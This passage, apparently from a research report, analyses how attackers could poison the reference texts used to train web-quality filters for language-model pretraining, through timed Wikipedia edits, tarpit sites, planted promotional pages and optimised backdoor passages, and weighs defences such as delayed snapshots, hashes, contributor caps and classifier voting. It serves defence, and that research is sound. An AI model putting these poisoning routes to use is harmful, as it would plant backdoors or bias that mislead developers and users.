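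An attacker who owns the pages can also rewrite them to score higher. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raised scores by rewriting text in the style of Wikipedia without changing the facts. They warn that malicious actors could use this weakness to get text that promotes their agenda past a filter. Unlike someone who comments on another person's page, the owner controls all the text the classifier scores.

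The text in *Winter Soldier* is at the other extreme. The researchers used an optimisation program to write passages that would teach a model a secret response without containing it. The passages worked in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, even though they made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. But they consist of unrelated words, stray punctuation and fragments of code, which is probably why NVIDIA's quality classifier rejected them all.

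If a classifier passes a share *q* of an attacker's pages, disabling it can multiply the number admitted by at most 1/*q*.

| Text | Classifier | Share that passes | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with planted comments | Olmo 3 | 47.1% | 2.1 times |
| Poison Fountain's text | DCLM | 42.6% | 2.3 times |
| Ordinary English pages | DCLM | 11.2% | 8.9 times |
| Winter Soldier's passages | NVIDIA | 0% | No fixed limit |

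The text that would benefit most from this attack is also the hardest to get into a reference source. A Wikipedia editor would delete a paragraph of unrelated words on sight, Reddit users would be unlikely to vote for it, and a language model grading web pages would presumably give it a low mark. Collections of shared chatbot conversations may be an exception, since nobody checks that each conversation makes sense. Even if the text got into one of these collections, the simple rules on length, symbols and repetition might remove similar pages from the crawl.

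### When altering the filter could be worth the trouble

Suppose an attacker wants *N* of their own pages in the training data, and that poisoning the reference set would raise the share passing the classifier from *q* to *q*′. If the other stages let everything through, the attacker saves

$$N\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{q'}\right)$$

pages. With *N* = 250 and a classifier that becomes completely permissive, the saving is about 280 pages if 47.1% passed before, and 24,750 if only 1% did. Reference poisoning makes sense only if it costs less than producing those extra pages and getting them crawled.

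Producing pages costs almost nothing, but getting them crawled can be difficult. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also examined tarpits, websites that generate endless pages of nonsense to waste a crawler's time. Common Crawl captured only 511 pages from the site of the developer of one tarpit, Nepenthes, in the first half of 2026. DCLM's pipeline kept 5.9% of the archived pages, or about 30 of the 511. At that rate, an attacker would need about eight such sites to get 250 pages into the training data in six months.

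Nepenthes imitates the word patterns of real prose, so its pages pass most of the simple rules, but DCLM's learned classifier stops most of them. Without that classifier, a single site might have supplied more than 250 pages. The researchers found a similar pattern with a tarpit built by a blogger. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of its archived pages, and across the three text pipelines, only near-duplicate removal and DCLM's classifier stopped any of them. An attacker with text like this and few crawled pages has the most reason to tamper with a reference source, but would still have to find one that accepts nonsense.

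Most other attackers who want to plant a backdoor can do so more directly through the reference sources themselves, because developers often train on Wikipedia as well as using it as a reference. Zhang, Rando and colleagues combined the estimate that 6.5% of English Wikipedia is open to timed edits with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the original OLMo training data, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably keep the real figure much lower, but an attacker who can get 250 documents into Wikipedia may not need the crawl.

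Unlike direct planting, reference poisoning can bring in pages that other people wrote. This doesn't help with a backdoor, because those pages won't contain the attacker's trigger. It could help someone who wants a model to absorb more of a viewpoint or sales message that is already on many websites. In the earlier example of miracle-cure sites, an ideal classifier trained with 21 planted documents would admit 300,000 pages, or about 400 million tokens. Writing that much text and getting it crawled would be a lot of work for an outsider.

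Graf and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of what the attack might achieve. The researchers trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured company in new comparisons. One of the poison rates they tested was 0.01%, which is about the share of DCLM's dataset that those 400 million tokens would make up. At that rate, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 71.2% of the time, up from 52.5%. After instruction training, the poison's effect shrank to 3.3 percentage points.

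Genuine websites would probably have a weaker effect than this, because Graf and colleagues' planted text repeated one claim in nearly the same form as the test questions. Many of the sites might also have passed the unpoisoned filter, in which case the attacker would add less than 0.01%. A real classifier, unlike an ideal one, would probably admit only some of the 300,000 pages.

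## Protecting the reference sources

Before they train a classifier, developers can copy, store and sample its examples in ways that make reference poisoning harder. Wikipedia's snapshots are the best-studied case. Timed edits work on them because an attacker can predict when the snapshot program will copy an article, and the edit has to last only until then. Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which would require an edit to last longer.

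### Shuffling or delaying a snapshot

One remedy is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker then can't tell whether the program will reach an article in the first minute or the last. If volunteers take Δ hours on average to revert a bad edit and the snapshot takes *T* hours, an edit made at the start has roughly a Δ/*T* chance of still being there when the program arrives. The share of articles protected is

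$$1-\frac{\Delta}{T}$$

With an average of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, Carlini and colleagues get 89.5%. For comparison, about 32% of the bad edits that volunteers revert last more than an hour, so an attacker who edits an hour before the copy succeeds about a third of the time. (The 6.5% success rate for timed edits was a deliberately cautious minimum, so it can't be compared with the 10.5% that shuffling lets through.)

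Shuffling takes little extra work on English Wikipedia, where a snapshot already took nearly a day. A small edition takes much less time to copy, so Wikimedia would have to spread the copying over a longer period to get the same protection.

The estimate is probably a little optimistic. About 10% of reverted edits last more than a day, and a one-day snapshot would include all of those, whatever order it was taken in, and some shorter-lived ones. The estimate also assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit from other accounts. If the attacker restored it four times and each version lasted 2.5 hours, the text would be live for 12.5 of the 24 hours and have about an even chance of being included.

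The other remedy is to take the snapshot, hold it for a while, and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime. The table shows the share of bad edits that volunteers revert within different waiting times. The last column applies those rates to the earlier example, in which an attacker needed 735 planted articles in the snapshot. It assumes the attacker edits each article just before the program copies it.

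| Waiting time | Share of bad edits reverted | Edits needed to keep 735 in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 1,470 |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 2,100 |
| 1 hour | 68% | 2,300 |
| 1 day | 90% | 7,350 |

A day's delay hardly matters for a monthly snapshot. Deciding whose reversions to apply is harder. If any account's changes counted, an attacker could use the waiting period to delete honest text. The percentages also cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, not bad edits that nobody noticed. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to respond by choosing quiet articles, or languages with few moderators, where reversions take longer.

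Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the weakness and both remedies. In May 2025, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and New Zealand were still recommending both remedies for sites like Wikipedia, in joint guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025). It is unclear whether the exports Wikimedia introduced in January 2026 use either remedy.

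### Choosing which revisions to use

Developers can act without waiting for Wikimedia. The new exports include articles' editing histories, as a Wikimedia Phabricator discussion of the exports' file names shows. For each article, a developer could take the newest revision that stood unchanged for at least a week. This would exclude any vandalism that volunteers revert within a week, however well the attacker timed the edit. But the full history is far larger than the current text, and a busy article may have no recent revision that stood for a week.

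A simpler method is to take two monthly snapshots and keep only the paragraphs that appear in both. If 6.5% of timed edits get into each snapshot and the two attempts are independent, only 0.4% get into both. The attacker who needed about 11,300 timed edits would now need about 174,000 pairs. The real number of pairs would be lower, because an article that few people watch is an easy target both times.

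A developer can also copy Wikipedia on a date that nobody else knows. Wikimedia Enterprise customers with a free account can request a fresh snapshot every month. If the developer picks a random moment in a 30-day month, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 0.35% chance of being live at that moment.

Some revisions come with information about their reliability. On the German-language Wikipedia, experienced editors mark revisions that they have checked for obvious vandalism, and a developer could use only those. Wikimedia Enterprise offers its customers "Credibility Signals" for vetting text as they receive it. Its *New API Features April 2023* (2023) lists a Revert Risk score among these signals, so a developer could drop revisions that editors seem likely to undo. The developer would have to choose the score at which to drop a revision, since Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility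 Signals* describes the signals as context, not as judgements of good and bad edits.

Waiting could help with Reddit too. If a developer collects a thread's scores some weeks after the last comment, moderators have time to delete spam and Reddit has time to remove bought votes. A delay would help little with collections of shared chatbot conversations, because nobody is reviewing them in the meantime.

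All these rules treat survival as a sign of quality, so they don't stop accurate, neutral edits that volunteers have no reason to remove. An attacker who knows that a developer waits a month can plant such text two months early. The joint guidance gives hidden watermarks as another example of edits that look valid to a human reviewer but affect a machine. In a small edition, even bad text can survive long enough to pass. A rule requiring text to be a year old would have accepted most of the faulty articles on Scots Wikipedia, since their author had been writing them for seven years.

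### Hashes and pinned versions

Once the reference set is a stored file, an attacker can try to replace it, for example by taking over the account that hosts it. The developer can detect a replacement with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. The developer records the number, recalculates it after each download, and rejects the file if the number has changed.

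Hashes work best with pinned versions. Pinning means requesting a particular version of a dataset instead of the newest one, so that the owner's legitimate updates don't cause hash mismatches. Both measures require few resources. Separate SHA-256 hashes for all 200,000 examples in a reference set like DCLM's would take up 6.4 megabytes.

A matching hash shows that a copy is unchanged, but not that the original was clean. If a snapshot already contains planted text when the developer hashes it, copies with that text will pass every later check. The recorded hash also has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit, because someone who controls the hosting account could replace both the file and a hash published beside it. A digital signature helps because the attacker would also have to steal the publisher's secret key. The publisher signs the dataset with that key, and anyone can check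 the signature with the matching public key.

Hashes are much less practical for a list of links. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million surviving images in Conceptual Captions 3M still matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. Web pages cited by Wikipedia may fail the check even more often, since their menus, dates and advertisements change often. Hashing only the main text of each page should reduce the losses.

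A looser comparison would keep more data but give up much of the protection. Carlini and colleagues considered perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, but rejected them because an attacker could design a poisoned image to match. The same problem probably applies to text. Adding a 50-word paragraph to a 1,000-word page leaves 95% of the new page identical to the old one, so a test for near-duplicates would likely accept it. A developer can avoid the problem by downloading the pages once and storing the text, although copyright and privacy rules may prevent them from sharing it.

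Published hashes protect a dataset only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of face images, included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection verified them. After the researchers contacted dataset maintainers, six large image datasets began to include SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent 75% of the requests they saw at domains they controlled.

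A developer who tries to verify a download may find the published hashes unusable. In September 2025, a user reported on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025) that the checksum files for the English Wikipedia snapshot were far too small. One had shrunk from 135 kilobytes to 23 kilobytes in a month, and another from 124 kilobytes to 476 bytes. Nothing in the report suggests an attack, but a developer would have had to wait for a correction or use the files unchecked.

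### Signed records of origin

A record of origin shows where each example came from. For a Wikipedia article, it might give the revision number, the editors, the date of copying and a hash of the text. The joint guidance recommends keeping such records in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes. Whoever alters an item signs the new version, and the developer stops the training run if the database fails its security check.

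These records make planted text easier to remove, though they don't stop an attacker from planting it. Suppose Wikipedia's volunteers expose a group of accounts that has been promoting a company for two years. A developer with good records could find every example those accounts had edited, remove those examples, and train a new classifier on the rest. Retraining takes minutes with fastText, but scoring the crawl again takes much longer, and any language model already trained on the old selection would remain unchanged.

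Carlini and colleagues also suggest public logs of what dataset publishers distribute, similar to the logs that record websites' security certificates. If every developer can compare a download with the same log, a compromised publisher can't send one of them a poisoned version unnoticed. Like a hash, such a log would show that everyone had received the same file, but that file could still contain text someone had planted in the original source.

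### Limits on each contributor

A cap on the number of examples from each author, account or domain would stop an attacker from submitting hundreds of planted documents through one account, which would otherwise be the easiest method. With a limit of five documents per account, the attacker who needed 735 would have to run at least 147 accounts and prevent anyone from linking them.

A strict cap can leave enough data. Keeping one conversation per IP address would cut WildChat from 1.04 million conversations to about 205,000, still enough for a reference set the size of DCLM's. The jailbreak that 211 users submitted 3,903 times would appear at most 211 times if each user had one address, and its share of the dataset would fall from nearly 0.4% to about 0.1%. But IP addresses are a poor substitute for people, because everyone in an office may share one and an attacker can rent many.

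A cap is harder to apply on Wikipedia because several people may have written parts of the same article, so the developer has to work out who wrote what from the edit history. A cap could still have limited the damage on Scots Wikipedia, but one user had worked on most of the articles, so it would have left the developer with a much smaller reference set.

Capping how much each domain can contribute to a reference collection can increase the poisoned share. OpenWebText, for example, draws heavily on large news sites. If a cap removes half of such a collection, all of it from those sites, an attacker whose pages are spread across many small domains loses none of them, and the poisoned share doubles. The cap also changes what the classifier learns to prefer, because it removes much of the news.

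A domain cap also doesn't limit how much one person can write. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study uses browser automation to post comments on many unrelated websites. If those sites' pages entered a reference set, the attacker could stay below the limit on every domain.

For crawled data, the joint guidance recommends trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. This suits pairs of images and captions, the agencies' example, but would be risky for text. The Pravda network republishes the same articles on hundreds of sites, so they would pass this test more easily than an original essay on a blog.

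### Old copies and new words

If a developer never updates the reference set, attackers have no further chance to poison it by editing its sources. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes real attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new submissions, and the attackers relied on that.

The drawback of an old copy is that it lacks newer terms. Suppose a new term appears ten times in the sample of crawl pages but never in an old reference set. In the word-count model used earlier, its weight would be the logarithm of 1/11, or −2.4. Five such terms would lower the score of an otherwise neutral 100-word page from 0.50 to 0.47. This small penalty could push a page below a fixed cut-off, and it would affect pages about new medicines, laws or technologies regardless of their quality.

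The developer could reduce this bias by taking the negative examples from an equally old crawl. The new terms would then be missing from both the positive and negative examples, so they would not affect the score. But the classifier would also fail to recognise new kinds of spam by their vocabulary, because the negative examples would not include any.

Another compromise is to add a small amount of recent text to an old reference set. If recent text makes up 5% of the set and an attacker controls 1% of that text, only 0.05% of the whole set is poisoned. However, nearly all the examples on new subjects would come from the recent text. If the attacker were promoting a product launched last month, the set would contain little honest text about it to offset the poisoned text.

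### What developers report and what agencies advise

Developers of published filters report using some of these measures, though apparently to improve quality or save work rather than to prevent poisoning. For example, Olmo 3's reference set comes from fixed datasets, and DCLM's developers set minimum scores for Reddit posts. Graf and colleagues describe web-address blocklists and duplicate removal in Olmo 3's pipeline, but these apply to the crawled pages that the classifier sorts. Developers may also have taken routine steps, such as checking hashes, without reporting them.

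Official guidance recommends many of the same protections for training data in general. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, published in March 2025, includes hash checks on web downloads, access controls and records of origin. It calls targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output for only a few inputs, notoriously hard to defend against. It lists data filtering as a possible defence but warns that poison may be very difficult to find in a large collection. Its sections on poisoning and supply chains don't discuss the examples used to train a filter. They come closest when they mention that AI developers depend on "data collection and scoring".

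In their joint guidance, the agencies ask model developers to attest to their filtering methods and, ideally, provide test results showing that the methods work. The guidance does not mention the data used to train a filter. A developer could therefore meet this request with good average results from a classifier that someone had poisoned to favour one narrow class of pages. The agencies also advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

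In *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends tracking where data came from, keeping dataset versions and vetting suppliers. The entry covers timed edits and attacks through changed web content, but not the data used to train filters. Poisoning is fifth on OWASP's 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*.

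NIST is preparing more detailed rules. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes security controls that will cover training data, among other things. ("Super intelligence" here means AI, since an executive order of September 2026 changed the term US agencies use.) NIST plans one set of controls for AI developers and in January 2026 released an outline of another for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI. A quality classifier is a predictive model, so either set could apply to its reference examples even if NIST never mentions web filters.

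## Building and checking classifiers that tolerate some bad examples

Protecting the sources can't keep out planted text that looks accurate and useful, so a developer should expect some of it to reach the reference set. The amount of harm depends on how the developer trains and uses the classifier.

### Splitting the examples and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method with a mathematical guarantee. The method splits the training examples into separate groups, trains one classifier on each group, and combines the classifiers' outputs by vote. A hash of each document's text alone decides its group, so adding a document can't move any of the others. A planted document lands in only one group and can change at most one vote, however cleverly the attacker writes it.

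Suppose the winning side gets *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the losing side *n*<sub>2</sub>, and the number of classifiers is odd, so that there are no ties. Levine and Feizi's theorem says that the decision stays the same after an attacker adds or removes up to

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

training documents. If 101 classifiers vote 80 to 21 to discard a page, the gap is 59 and the decision survives any 29 planted documents. Even if all 29 flip a vote, the page still loses by 51 to 50. In the earlier example, 21 planted documents were enough to get a rare class of pages past an ideal classifier, but they could not get this page past the vote.

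The guarantee applies to each page separately, so unlike the limit on overall error described earlier, it also covers narrow attacks. The developer can also work out the margin after the fact, even if some of the examples were already poisoned. If the vote on a page was 80 to 21, 29 poisoned documents could not have changed the result. If a page was rejected by 55 to 46, the guarantee covers only four.

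Rewriting a document counts as removing one and adding another, and the two versions may fall into different groups. The guarantee for the 80-to-21 page therefore covers only 14 edited Wikipedia articles. A developer could restore it to 29 by hashing each article's title instead of its text, which would keep both versions in the same group. Hashing Reddit posts by account name would give a stronger guarantee, measured in accounts instead of documents, because all of one account's posts would share a group.

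The guarantee holds only if each classifier learns its vocabulary from its own group and training gives the same result every time. fastText usually breaks the second condition because it trains on several processor cores at once, which makes its results vary slightly. If the reference set always contains exactly 200,000 documents, each planted document replaces a legitimate one and counts as two changes. The developer can avoid this by including every document whose hash falls below a fixed limit.

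### How much protection the vote gives

With 101 classifiers, the guarantee covers at most 50 poisoned documents, or 0.025% of a reference set of 200,000. To guarantee protection when 1% of the set is poisoned, a developer would need at least 4,001 groups, each with about 50 good examples. The method works much better against a small, narrow attack than a broad one.

Even against a narrow attack, voting helps only modestly if the classifiers are ideal. A single planted document makes up about 0.05% of the good examples in its group, above the 0.01% required by the condition derived earlier, so one document could change one vote. An attacker who can't predict the groups would need about 71 documents on average to reach 51 groups, compared with 21 documents without the vote.

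Voting probably protects real classifiers better than its guarantee implies, because they learn little from one example. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this with 1.28 million images. They put a black square on some training images and labeled them falsely, so that a model would learn to give that label to any image with the square. With 32 poisoned images, the attack worked on 70% of test images against a single model but on 23% against a vote of 16 models, although the guarantee for 16 models covers at most eight images. With 384 poisoned images, the vote reduced the attack's success rate only from 98% to 97%. When the square was a single pixel, fooling one model took far more poisoned images and the vote was far more effective, reducing the success rate from 67% to 0.35% with 1,281 poisoned images.

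Wang and Feizi's explanation is that an attack often needs a minimum number of examples, not just a minimum share. Splitting the data reduces the number in each group but leaves the share about the same. A similar effect seems likely with text. For *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a fastText quality classifier that ignored any word occurring fewer than five times in its training set. With that setting, a classifier whose group contained one planted document would ignore a new product name unless the document repeated it at least five times.

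### What the vote costs

Smaller groups make less accurate classifiers. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results for two sets of images. The last column gives how many training images an attacker can add or remove while the vote is still guaranteed to be correct for half of the test images.

| Training images | Groups | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
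|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 photos of animals and vehicles | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 photos of animals and vehicles | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

Digits are easy to recognise, so even classifiers trained on only 20 images each did well when their votes were combined. With the photos, increasing the number of groups from 50 to 250 made the vote less accurate and less robust, because the winning label no longer led by a wide margin.

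As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the number of training examples by the number that one classifier needs to do the job well. Splitting 400,000 documents into 101 groups leaves about 3,960 for each classifier. It is uncertain whether that is enough for a quality classifier, but a developer could find out with little compute by training one classifier on one group and checking which pages it keeps.

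If a classifier can learn from fewer examples, the training data can be split into more groups. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that if their conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence, provided that the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible. Just by training on altered copies of the images, they doubled the number of changes to the training data that voting could tolerate on one image set and tripled it on another, with no loss of accuracy. For web text, a classifier built on a pretrained language model might need fewer examples than fastText, though it would be slower. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also strengthens the guarantee, by reusing each example in several classifiers according to a fixed plan.

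The developer also has to score the crawl 101 times. By Wang, Fu and colleagues' figures, fastText takes 1,000 hours to score 15 trillion tokens on a machine with 80 processors. At that rate, 101 passes would take about eleven and a half years on the same machine, or six weeks on 8,080 processors.

Voting with 101 classifiers can be made to take less computation. A two-class fastText model amounts to one number per word or word pair, so a program could read each page once and look up 101 numbers for each word or pair. Alternatively, one ordinary classifier could score the whole crawl, and only the pages it accepts would go to the vote. If it keeps 10% of pages, this takes the equivalent of about 11 passes over the crawl. Poisoning still can't admit a page that loses the vote by a wide margin, but it could make the first classifier drop a good page before the vote. For neural networks, Wang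 and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Sixteen narrow networks took about six times as long to classify images as one wide network, but less time to train.

Wang and Feizi describe a variant called Temporal Aggregation, which groups training data by time instead of at random and trains each classifier on a different period. A developer could train one classifier on each of several monthly Wikipedia snapshots, and vandalism that got into only one snapshot would affect only one vote. Edits that volunteers accepted could remain in every later snapshot and affect all of those votes.

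### Combining classifiers with different reference sets

A developer can train a separate classifier on each of several unrelated reference sets instead of splitting one set. An attacker who plants text on Reddit then has no influence over a classifier trained on textbooks, for example. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines the classifiers' results.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset that uses three classifiers. Each one ranks the pages and divides them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three group numbers, so a page in the top 5% for any one classifier gets the top score. The combination rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for the individual classifiers, and gave slightly better average benchmark results than any of them.

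The same rule also makes poisoning easier, because a poisoner has to corrupt only the weakest of the three reference sets. In Nemotron-CC, pages that the classifiers rate highly also skip the simple rules for removing junk. Su and colleagues then had a language model rewrite high-quality pages in several forms, which produced about 3.4 new tokens for every original token.

Requiring classifiers to agree before keeping a page makes an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each of three independent classifiers, and none of them would otherwise accept the attacker's target pages. The attack has a 27% chance of success if one acceptance is enough, 2.8% if two are necessary, and 0.1% if all three are. Requiring agreement helps less if one classifier would accept the target pages without being corrupted, because the attacker then has one fewer to corrupt.

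Requiring classifiers to agree can discard most of the text. Su and colleagues compared the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on one crawl and found 11.4 million pages that at least one of them rated as high quality. The two agreed on only 10.1% of those pages. A developer who kept only the DCLM selections that FineWeb-Edu's classifier also chose would lose 84% of them. The pages that remain may be better, though. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that their language models consistently improved when they kept only pages that several classifiers chose.

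The classifiers also have to learn from different pages. Two of Nemotron-CC's three classifiers learned from the same 460,000 web pages, graded by different language models. If one grading model had a hidden bias, the other might not share it, but a planted page in that sample would reach both classifiers.

Some filters have no reference set to poison. Emami Gohari and colleagues use a readability formula alongside their classifiers for GneissWeb. The formula adds the number of words on a page to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides the total by the number of sentences. Editing Wikipedia can't change this formula, though any writer can satisfy it by using short sentences.

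### Removing suspicious examples

Developers can also try to find planted documents and delete them before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five automatic methods of doing this on linear classifiers. Two remove examples far from the average of their class, measured in different ways. The others remove examples that are far from their nearest neighbours, that don't fit the main patterns in the data, or that a first version of the classifier fits badly. Each method discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

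These five defences stopped the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, which were not designed with such defences in mind. The researchers then designed attacks to get past all five. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

Koh and colleagues placed their poisoned examples close together, so that each one had near neighbours and looked normal, and the classifier was more likely to fit the whole cluster. They proved that for common linear classifiers, under certain conditions, repeating two different examples can do as much damage as any more varied set of the same size. Adding a little random noise to the copies keeps a defender from catching them as duplicates. To get past the methods based on class averages, they chose examples that stayed just inside the limits.

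Someone poisoning reference texts would have a harder job than Koh and colleagues' attackers, who knew the clean training data and the defender's methods, could add examples to both classes, and could use collections of words that no person would write. Removing badly fitted examples became much more effective when the defender trained the classifier in a way the attackers didn't expect, which gives developers a reason to keep some details of their training private.

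However, a narrow attack leaves very little for these methods to detect. Twenty-one planted documents about the same products would be one another's nearest neighbours. Discarding 5% of a 200,000-document reference set would also remove 10,000 documents, many of them probably honest text on unusual subjects.

Another approach is to remove examples that have too much influence on the classifier. Nelson and colleagues proposed a method for spam filters that trains a model with and without each new example and rejects the example if it makes the results much worse. The method requires a trusted set of examples to start from. It also tests examples one at a time, and no single document among 200,000 is likely to change the results much. The developer would have to measure the effect on the pages the attacker is targeting, without knowing which pages those are.

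A stronger penalty on large weights isn't a reliable substitute for cleaning the data. It limits what a classifier can learn from a rare planted word, as the earlier calculation showed. But Koh and colleagues found that it can make a broad attack more damaging, because the classifier is less free to fit both the honest and the poisoned examples.

A large developer could afford to have people read the whole reference set. At a minute per document, 200,000 documents would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years' work for one person. Readers would catch nonsense and obvious advertising, but they would probably pass an accurate paragraph about a real product, and they might not notice 20 others like it scattered through the set.

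### Comparing the old classifier with the new one

When a developer updates a reference set, comparing the old and new classifiers can reveal unintended changes. The developer trains one classifier on each copy of the set, with the same negative examples and settings, and runs both over the same crawl. The developer then compares the share of pages each classifier keeps by topic and by website, and reads samples from wherever the difference is largest. This takes one extra pass over the crawl, far less computation than a vote of 101 classifiers.

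A broad attack should show up in the topic shares, but a narrow one almost certainly wouldn't. In the earlier example, the target class has 300,000 pages in a pool of 30 billion. If the old classifier kept 5% of the class and the poisoned one keeps all of it, the attack adds 285,000 pages. If the developer sorts the 3 billion kept pages into 50 topics of equal size, each topic has 60 million pages, and the attack enlarges one of them by less than 0.5%. Legitimate updates to the reference set could easily cause larger changes.

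Reading random samples wouldn't help much either. If the update replaces 5% of the kept pages for various reasons, 150 million pages are new, and about one in 530 of those comes from the target class. Someone who read 500 of the new pages would have about a 60% chance of seeing at least one from the target class, and would have no reason to find it suspicious.

Finer comparisons have a better chance:

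- **By website.** If the 300,000 pages belong to 300 sites, the share kept from each site jumps from 5% to 100%, which would put those sites near the top of a sorted list. If every page is on a different site, the list shows nothing unusual.
- **By cluster.** A program could sort the 150 million new pages into 10,000 clusters by meaning, with about 15,000 pages in each. The target class could then fill 19 clusters almost completely, provided that the program separates it from similar pages.
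- **By word.** With a word-count or fastText model, a developer can list the words whose weights rose most. In the earlier word-count example, the planted product names rose far more than the sales words. Names from genuine news would rise in the same way, so someone would still have to check the list.

The comparison by word looks the most promising against a narrow attack, because it doesn't depend on how many pages the attack admits. It doesn't work for classifiers that use a numerical summary of a page's meaning, because their weights don't correspond to particular words.

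An auditor should expect some strange results even from a classifier that no one has attacked. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier with DCLM's recipe and read pages that it scored near 0% and near 100%. Many of the low-scoring pages, including news articles, were well written and informative, and many of the high-scoring ones were noise. They suspect that the classifier had learned to treat news and other text without questions and answers as low quality, because such text was common among its negative examples. An auditor who found the same pattern after an update could easily mistake it for poisoning, or dismiss real poisoning as a similar quirk.

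Comparing old and new copies also can't reveal poison that is in both. To look for it, the developer could retrain the classifier with one source left out at a time, such as the Reddit answers, and see which pages it classifies differently.

Testing the finished language model is a last chance to notice a problem. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider systematic political bias fairly easy to detect in standard evaluations. Such evaluations may catch a broad slant, but they are unlikely to include questions about one minor product or a local dispute. Banerjee and Aarne also list training data auditing, including records of where the data came from, among four kinds of defence they consider significantly underdeveloped.

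### Relying on benchmarks or grading models instead

A developer can choose reference texts by testing whether they improve a language model. Wang, Fu and colleagues started with a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They trained it on 10 billion more, with 30% of the weight on the candidate text, and measured the change in its benchmark scores. One test took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model of that size from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

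This method relies on the benchmarks and the starting model being trustworthy. It would reject a collection that was mostly junk, but it evaluates each collection as a whole. At a poisoned share of 0.01%, only about 300,000 of the 10 billion tokens would be planted, too few to affect the scores noticeably. The collections that passed also included OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive, so attackers could still use the same routes to plant text in those sources.

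Benchmark Targeted Ranking (BETR) goes further by favouring pages that resemble benchmark questions. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, compared it with a classifier trained on OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive. Models with 1 billion parameters averaged 53.8 after training on pages chosen with BETR, and 51.4 with the other classifier. A filter aimed at benchmarks should do well on them, so the difference may overstate how much better the text is in general.

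Benchmarks are easier to protect than a Reddit forum because they are small, fixed and widely read. ARC-Easy's training set, for example, has about 2,250 questions, which one person could check in a couple of days. But each question also carries more weight, and 21 planted questions would make up almost 1% of the set. A filter trained on benchmark questions may also favour pages that contain leaked ones, as DCLM's classifier did by accident. That would make the benchmarks less useful for checking the filter.

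When a language model does the grading, as in FineWeb-Edu and Beam, the developer has to trust that model and its instructions instead. That trust may be partly circular, because the grading model learned from filtered web pages. Su and colleagues hope for a cycle in which better data produce language models that write better text and judge quality better. If a poisoned filter biased one generation of models, the same cycle could in principle carry that bias into the grades that train the next filter.
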